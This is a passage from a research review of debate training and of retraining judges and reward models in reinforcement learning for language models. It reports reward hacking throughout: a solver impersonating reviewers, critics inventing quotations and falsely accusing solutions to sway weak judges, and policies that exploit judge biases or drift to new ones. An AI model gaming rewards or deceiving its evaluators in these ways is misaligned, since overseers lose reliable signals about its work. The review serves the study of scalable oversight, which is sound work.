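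Late in debate training, the solver no longer showed the baseline's hacking behaviors, such as impersonation, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which often persuaded the judge, and to quibble over ambiguous wording, which rarely won a majority of votes. In one debate, the solver had minimized an expression by setting a quantity to a value it could not take. The critic identified the error in fewer than 100 words, and the judge checked the algebra and agreed. In another, the critic raised a spurious objection to a correct solution about a geometric sequence, and the judge worked through the solution and rejected the objection.

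The size of the effect is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at one problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so none tested a single player at the lower rate. Some of the delay in reward hacking could therefore come from slower training. The lower rate might also explain part of the higher peak, but slower training would not obviously explain why the solver stopped impersonating reviewers.

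### Wins between earlier and later checkpoints

The solver and critic have different tasks, so the solver's win rate need not be one half. But as in the older coevolution experiments, the rate can stay flat while both sides improve. Kenton and colleagues give this as their reason for comparing checkpoints, the versions of the policy saved during training. They matched each solver against critics from its own checkpoint and from checkpoints saved 5% of training earlier and later.

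This table uses invented numbers to show the idea. Each entry is the solver's win rate.

| Critic from | Solver from 20% of training | Solver from 25% | Solver from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of training | 0.60 | 0.64 | – |
| 25% of training | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 30% of training | – | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The diagonal contains the ordinary self-play win rates, which don't change. The solver's win rate rises along each row, as the solver improves against a fixed critic, and falls down each column, as the critic improves against a fixed solver. If both had stopped learning, every entry would be 0.60.

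In the real table, the solver's win rate increased along the rows until about 40% of the way through training and decreased down the columns for roughly the first 25%. After that, it showed no consistent trend or clear cycling. Accuracy on the answer key also leveled off about 40% of the way through training, so in this run the solver stopped making real progress at about the same time as it stopped improving against the critic.

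The table could not have established this without the key because, like a comparison with stored ancestors, it cannot distinguish better solutions from better exploitation of the judge. Comparing only neighboring checkpoints could also miss a slow cycle, because a strategy might return after half of the training without ever being compared with the version that beats it.

Arnesen and colleagues used a fuller comparison two years earlier, in which every checkpoint debated every other. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by self-play to argue for assigned answers to the short-story questions, with a fixed judge based on GPT-4 Turbo. The fully trained debaters won 67% of their debates against other checkpoints, compared with 31% for the model before self-play. The judge's accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model rose by four points. Training a model to argue without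 an opponent produced no such gain.

GPT-4o, which had not supplied any training reward, also judged the same checkpoints. The debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the models that argued alone. This suggests that the debaters had learned arguments that persuade judges in general, and the accompanying rise in accuracy suggests that these arguments were informative. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much from the stories. Rebuttals seemed to contribute little, because judging was just as accurate with one round of speeches as with two. The researchers assigned the answers, so the experiment could not show whether debate makes a policy choose correct answers more often.

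### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate rewards the critic for exposing the solver's errors, but also for exploiting the judge's. In early DeepMind runs without a length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long arguments. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, the solver's accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, every solution gets a reward near zero, so training barely favors correct solutions. That would explain why accuracy stopped improving, but its collapse suggests that the remaining differences in reward favored worse solutions.

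Kenton and colleagues responded by setting limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing critiques that exceeded them. All three limits kept training stable, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to exploitation of the judge by default. The limits have a drawback, because a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain.

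The critic's instructions affected its behavior much less than the reward did. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it behaved the same way as a critic whose prompt had told it to attack.

To test how much the results depend on the judge's ability, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The baseline deteriorated fastest. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more, bringing accuracy close to that of ordinary debate under the stronger judge. The reply had not helped with the stronger judge.

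The quality of the arguments did not improve in the same way. Without a reply from the solver, the critic invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and easily swayed the weakened judge. When the solver could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations too, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. Kenton and colleagues had also hoped both sides would behave better. In a separate test, they told the critic to mislead the weakened judge and the solver to give wrong answers. The solver soon stopped following its instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate, although the critic continued to invent errors and the judge's verdicts were worse.

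In concurrent work, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver's answers and the judge's verdicts diverged even more. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, by debate on competition problems, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The solver's accuracy rose during training and ended between the accuracies of a run without a critic and a run rewarded by an answer key. But in the version where each side wrote twice, the judge's agreement with the answer key fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mostly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

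The critic had learned to condemn every solution, right or wrong, in emotive language. In its first turn it often called the solution correct, and in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply, it declared it wrong. A judge as capable as the debaters resisted this for longer but showed a similar trend.

Accuracy could improve while the judge got worse because, as in GRPO, only the differences in reward between attempts at the same problem matter. Suppose the critic's attacks leave a correct solution with a 20% chance of acceptance and a wrong one with 5%. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they still get a higher average reward than wrong ones, so the policy keeps learning. Rejecting correct solutions is the opposite of the error in the DeepMind baseline, where the judge accepted wrong solutions and the policy learned to produce them.

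This also means that the policy's answers are not always getting worse when MCC falls. Letting the judge deteriorate indefinitely is still unsafe, because the difference between the two acceptance rates disappears if the critic's attacks eventually push both to zero.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to task difficulty. Qwen3 could already solve most of the problems Wells and colleagues used, and they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, apparently to leave room for improvement. Length limits may also matter, since critiques in Wells and colleagues' experiment could run to several hundred words, far more than the DeepMind limits allowed. Giving the critic the last word cannot by itself explain the contrast, because the critic also had the last word in the main DeepMind experiment, where the judge remained stable. The cause remains uncertain because the two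 projects used different models, judges and training methods, and Wells and colleagues showed results for only one random seed.

### Whether the critic needs to be trained

A frozen critic is the closest equivalent in debate to a fixed opponent. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with frozen critics matched the baseline or did worse, and conclude that the critic must learn along with the solver. If so, an opponent that keeps learning can protect against judge errors as well as conceal them.

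Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, reached a different result in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). For each of 28 difficult questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, acting as judge, estimated the probability that each solution was correct after reading each critique. The researchers did not train any models, but simulated training by selecting the solutions and critiques that did best with the judge.

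The strength of this selection is adjustable. If n solutions are drawn at random from a pool of N, with repeats allowed, and the highest-scoring one is kept, the solution with rank i from the bottom has the probability

(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ

of being chosen. With a pool of 50 and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance and the top five together have 65%. The same method, with the ranking reversed, selects the most damaging critiques.

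On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. This is over-optimization, even though no model's weights changed. Adding a critic largely removed the effect. Also selecting the critic's best attempts did not measurably change accuracy on programming problems, visual puzzles or formal proofs. One contributor to the discussion reported in a follow-up comment that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while choosing the most damaging critique added little except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

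Stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, usually because they included a numerical counterexample. One problem asked for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. The proposed program used a formula that happened to fit the single sample case. A weak critique mistakenly reported that the formula also fit a few other small cases, and the judge gave the program a 59% probability of being right. A stronger critique said that the walk takes 4 steps on average on a network with two branches of length one, whereas the formula gives 6, and the probability fell to zero. The critique was right that the formula fails, but the correct average is 5, and the judge did not catch the arithmetic mistake.

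The two results on fixed critics may be compatible. A frozen critic and a frozen judge together form a more elaborate frozen judge, which can have its own blind spots. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimization will find flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something is added to prevent it. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions may be too weak to find the flaws that a frozen critic misses, while many steps of reinforcement learning could find them. Arcadia Alignment calls the question open and says that training the critic may help only once the solver can exploit an untrained one.

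Selection within one question also leaves out a central feature of training, which is that a policy can reuse tricks from one problem on others. Tricks that work on judges seem to transfer easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the policy rewarded by the answer key did much worse on held-out problems than on training problems. The gap in reward was smaller for the policy rewarded by the judge. They suggest that a judge's errors may be similar across problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each one. If so, a method that treats every question separately would underestimate how fast a policy learns to exploit a judge, and perhaps also how much a critic gains from learning to respond.

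The critic's strength could matter too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested untrained critics with five pairings of stronger debaters and weaker judges, on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairings, a critic made the judge noticeably more accurate, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Its false-positive rate was 7 to 10 points lower than with the solver alone. The other two pairings showed no benefit.

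In the successful pairings, the critics were better than their judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked the critics' claims. In the other pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critique rather than check it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but their condition fits the DeepMind results fairly well. The standard judge worked through the solution and the critique step by step and was hard to mislead, while the weakened judge could not reason this way and was easily misled. Making a judge commit to its own answer first, as Zhou did, is another way to encourage checking.

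Their results on replies are less consistent. Elasky and colleagues found that further exchanges after the first critique made no difference, whereas the reply helped DeepMind's weakened judge. Perhaps untrained critics make fewer false accusations, which would leave the solver with less to correct. Nobody has tested this by comparing trained and untrained critics with the same judge.

A critic's information is also of limited use if it doesn't affect the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on the answer key in two ways, with the solver frozen. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdict.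 Either could help explain why debate stopped short of the accuracy reached with the answer key, although they say they do not know why it leveled off.

The role of an opponent that keeps learning is therefore still unclear in both kinds of game. The frozen-critic runs at DeepMind were preliminary, and the paper does not report how strong those critics were compared with the trained ones. A better test would be to freeze a critic partway through debate training and continue to train the solver. If the solver then began to exploit the judge while a solver with a learning critic did not, that would show that the critic's continued learning prevents the drift.

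## Retraining the judge alongside the policy

The debate experiments kept the judge frozen and trained a critic to point out what it missed. A more direct remedy is to correct the judge with the answers the policy has just learned to write. The loop usually has five steps:

1. The policy trains against the current judge, which stays fixed for the round.
2. The trained policy writes new answers.
3. A source other than the judge labels them, for example by picking the better of two.
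4. The judge trains on the new labels, often together with the old ones.
5. The next round begins, either from the latest policy or from the starting model.

Retraining changes the judge through the labels in step 3, which can come from people, an answer key, a program's tests or another model. A self-rewarding model's judge also changes, but only because it shares the policy's weights.

The source of the labels limits what retraining can achieve. In the two-answer game, the judge prefers the wrong answer X with probability 0.7, and X reaches half of all answers in about five rounds. If the labels come from a source that prefers X with probability 0.6, X still reaches half in about nine rounds, even when the retrained judge matches that source perfectly.

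The timing of retraining also matters, because comparisons of X with the correct answer C become rare once X takes over. Of 1,000 pairs drawn from the policy, about 20 contain both answers at the start, 480 in round 5 and 9 in round 10. A judge retrained only on round 10's answers would have very few examples from which to learn that C is better than X, which is a good reason to keep the older pairs.

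### Four rounds with simulated raters

When people supply the labels, developers call the loop iterated RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied a small version in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the judges had 70 million. A reward model with seven billion parameters replaced the human raters. Each of the four rounds added labels for answers to 1,000 instructions.

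In the first round, the large model's score for the policy collapsed once the KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200. With fourth-round judges and the policy restarted each round, the score stayed positive at that distance. Training each judge on all the labels so far worked best, but a judge trained only on the latest round's labels, with no more data than the first judge, also avoided the collapse. Fresh answers therefore seem to help even when the amount of data doesn't increase.

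Retraining the judge did not fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the latest weights, the average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which fits the shortage of useful pairs in the two-answer game.

Gains faded after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after four. The same large model labeled the answers and measured the results, which weakens the check. Where its judgments differ from people's, the error would pass into the judges and go unnoticed.

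### Labels from the way an answer was made

*J-Zero* labels its judge's training pairs by how the answers were produced, rather than by the judge's own verdicts. A Challenger writes tasks, a Solver answers them, and the judge, an eight-billion-parameter reward model, scores the answers. After each round, the judge trains on two kinds of pairs. In the first, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the second, the Challenger splits a task into parts and combines the Solver's answers to them. This combined answer counts as better than the Solver's direct answer to the task.

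These labels are assumptions, and *J-Zero* checked them against Claude Opus 4.8's judgments. Those judgments matched 88% of the Solver-over-Challenger labels at first and about 66% later. By this measure, most of the labels for combined answers were wrong in the first three rounds. Agreement on them rose from 21% in the first round to over 50% in the fourth, and later reached 70% to 80%.

Retraining helped all the same. The table gives average scores for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

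| Judge | Benchmarks with answer keys or fixed rules | Open-ended benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| Frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| Retrained each round | 54.38 | 20.81 |

The frozen judge still produced about 80% of the gain on the first group of benchmarks and 60% on the open-ended ones, which are scored by language models. Its run kept pace for three rounds and then leveled off. *J-Zero* attributes the leveling off to the frozen judge's scores no longer separating good answers from bad ones. That is a loss of training signal rather than drift toward the judge's errors, so the experiment supports retraining the judge but doesn't show that retraining corrects an exploited error. The published curves also stop at each run's best checkpoint, so they would not show a later decline.

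Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, removed the judge instead. One model, the Proposer, writes a question and a hint. The Generator answers with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to favor the answer written with the hint. For an unaided answer a of T tokens to question q, the effect of hint h is

δ = (1/T) Σ [log π(a_t | q, a_<t) − log π(a_t | q, h, a_<t)]

where a_t is one token and a_<t are those before it. A large δ means that the hint makes the Generator's own unaided answer much less probable. The Proposer earns more for a larger δ, but the Generator trains only on pairs from the lower half, partly because hints with a large effect may give the answer away.

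After two rounds, the average score over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for a Qwen model and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. Six of the seven measures use answer keys or fixed rules. The method has no judge to exploit, but it assumes that hints improve answers. When *J-Zero* reran the method for longer, performance peaked in the second round and then declined.

### Replacing the judge only when it passes a test

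*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) ties the judge more firmly to outside evidence. Its system searches over versions of the program code around a language model instead of training weights, and the same search edits both the agents that do a task and the evaluators that judge them. An evaluator stays fixed for a period called an epoch. A challenger then replaces it only if it scores higher on fixed examples with known verdicts, such as human grades for Olympiad proofs. If every estimated score is within η of the true one, the new evaluator can be at most 2η worse than the old one on those examples.

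On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks scored by tests, the best agent passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search guided by the tests alone. The evolving code reviewer was therefore useful, but measuring the benefit of updating it would require a comparison with a frozen reviewer.

The results for scientific papers have no comparable outside check. At similar search cost, automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers from the evolved writer and 21.8% from the baseline writer. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the evolved writer, and no humans reviewed the papers.

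The search did reduce a known bias toward AI-written papers. The baseline's reviewer accepted them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues rewarded later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier one had accepted, and the resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates while still matching 80% of real acceptance decisions. But the reward did not depend on a paper's quality, so equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two kinds of papers are equally good, which the experiment did not establish.

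### Settling on a new shared error

Retraining a judge can remove its old error but introduce a new one that favors the policy's outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and judges that adapt to each other often develop the same blind spots.

The danger seems greatest when the judge's training does not reward it for being right. In *EvoRubrics*, Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen3-4B model in two roles, with separate added weights for each. One role, the policy, answers medical questions. The other writes rubrics (lists of grading criteria), which a separate model applies. In the main version, a rubric earns a higher reward if it resembles one written in advance and helps the policy improve as measured by that prewritten rubric. Another version drops the prewritten rubric and rewards a rubric for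 spreading scores apart, covering varied criteria and helping the policy score higher under that same rubric.

| Source of the rubrics | HealthBench Hard (points) | RaR-Medicine (points) | FollowBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 13.04 | 12.35 | 38.76 |
| Fixed, written in advance | 15.82 | 11.41 | 32.50 |
| Evolving, with the anchor | 20.80 | 16.36 | 53.92 |
| Evolving, without the anchor | 18.85 | 11.32 | 34.47 |

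When trained on HealthBench questions without the anchor, the policy improved on the hard questions from that set but got slightly worse on other medical questions and on general instructions. Fixed rubrics led to similar losses, so retraining the judge may not be the cause, although the pattern would also fit the policy and rubrics settling on narrow standards together. DeepSeek-V3.2 both applied the rubrics in training and scored the HealthBench answers afterward, and each experiment ran once. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that training the policy and the judge from one base model could amplify their shared biases.

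The Olympiad proof scores reported by Iacob and colleagues are another hint of a shared error. Their best evolved prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7 from three graders, compared with 4.07 for a prover designed by people. Without the grader that came from the same search as the evolved prover, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08, respectively. The standard errors are about 0.4, so the pattern could be due to chance.

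Regular retraining also doesn't guarantee a useful signal. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) alternated between training a policy and its rubric writer on a fixed schedule. On 100 test prompts, the share on which every answer got the same reward stayed near 30% through step 800, then reached 44% at step 1,000. Average benchmark scores rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 in the second half of training. Equal rewards can mean that the rubric is too crude or that the answers have become alike, and the judge needs retraining only in the first case. Chen and colleagues therefore propose retraining the rubric writer on cases where varied answers got nearly equal scores.

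### Moving the pressure to another error

After a judge is corrected, training still pushes the policy to raise the judge's score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty to a reward model's score and trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. With the strongest penalty, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels.

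The penalty clearly caused the harm, but perhaps not only by pushing the policy to exploit another of the reward model's errors. Expressing doubt takes words, so a length penalty directly discourages it, even if the reward model has no preference for confidence.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of retraining in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a Qwen model to reply as a counselor, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on MindEval, a counseling benchmark, fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay".

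The researchers collected about 15,000 pairs that illustrated such habits, added them to the reward model's original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. When they trained a policy against it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell, but most of the policy's habits were different. The new reward model's accuracy on its test set was 78.61%, barely changed from the original's 78.48%.

This is good evidence that one round of correction may not be enough, but the new labels had a flaw. An answer could count as a winner only if the old reward model scored it in the top quarter. The pairs could therefore teach the new model to avoid the listed habits while still repeating the old model's unlisted errors.

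Continual correction worked better. In the same paper's main method, the reward model stays fixed, but a language model reads 32 recent answers every five steps and can add a penalty for a habit that the reward model seems to reward. Another model checks each new answer for all the penalized habits, and the reward drops by 0.5 points for each one found. Late in training, MindEval scores averaged 3.84, compared with 3.39 for the reward model alone. The model that proposed the penalties also judged these results, but the advantage held with a different judge, at 4.05 to 3.59. The method can only penalize habits that have already appeared.

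An unchanged test score like the reward model's is not reassuring. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction from a shift to another error, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. This is because training moves the policy to answers outside the set, and which ones it reaches depends partly on the starting policy. Their proof uses four cases that have identical results on the fixed set but different outcomes after training.

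Telling the cases apart requires training policies with the old and new judges, then comparing the policies' true quality and other features the judge might overrate. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed reported all of this evidence. The same limit applies to the fixed examples that Iacob and colleagues use to decide when to replace an evaluator.

### Comparing scores from different rounds

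A new judge also changes the scale of measurement. Suppose the first policy scores 0.70 with the first judge, and the second policy scores 0.65 with a stricter second judge. The policy seems to have gotten worse. If the second judge gives the first policy's old answers only 0.50, the change splits into two parts:

0.65 − 0.70 = (0.65 − 0.50) + (0.50 − 0.70)

The policy improved by 0.15 according to the new judge, while switching judges lowered scores by 0.20. Rescoring the old answers with the new judge makes the scores comparable, but they may still be wrong because the new judge may overrate the second policy. The self-play win rate does not reveal the switch because it stays at one half under both judges, apart from any effect of reading order.

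Measures that don't use a separate judge can also change scale between rounds. Huang and colleagues found that the median δ rose between rounds, but the Generator that computes δ had also changed. They took the rise as a sign that the Proposer was writing more useful hints for a stronger Generator, but it is hard to interpret unless the new Generator also scores the old questions and hints.

*HarnessRL* (2026) uses recorded answers to decide whether to accept a change to a rubric. A higher reward cannot justify the change, because a more lenient rubric would also raise the reward. When the change targets a criterion that rewards something other than quality, the system regrades the recorded answers and accepts the change only if their score falls.

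When Iacob and colleagues replace an evaluator, they erase every score that depended on it but keep the work itself, which the new evaluator grades when the search returns to it. In a control run that kept the old scores, the ranking of agents hardly changed after a replacement, so the new evaluator had little influence. Making replacements rarer over time can limit the amount of regrading. If each replacement comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, regrading all the earlier work every time adds at most two evaluations for each original one.
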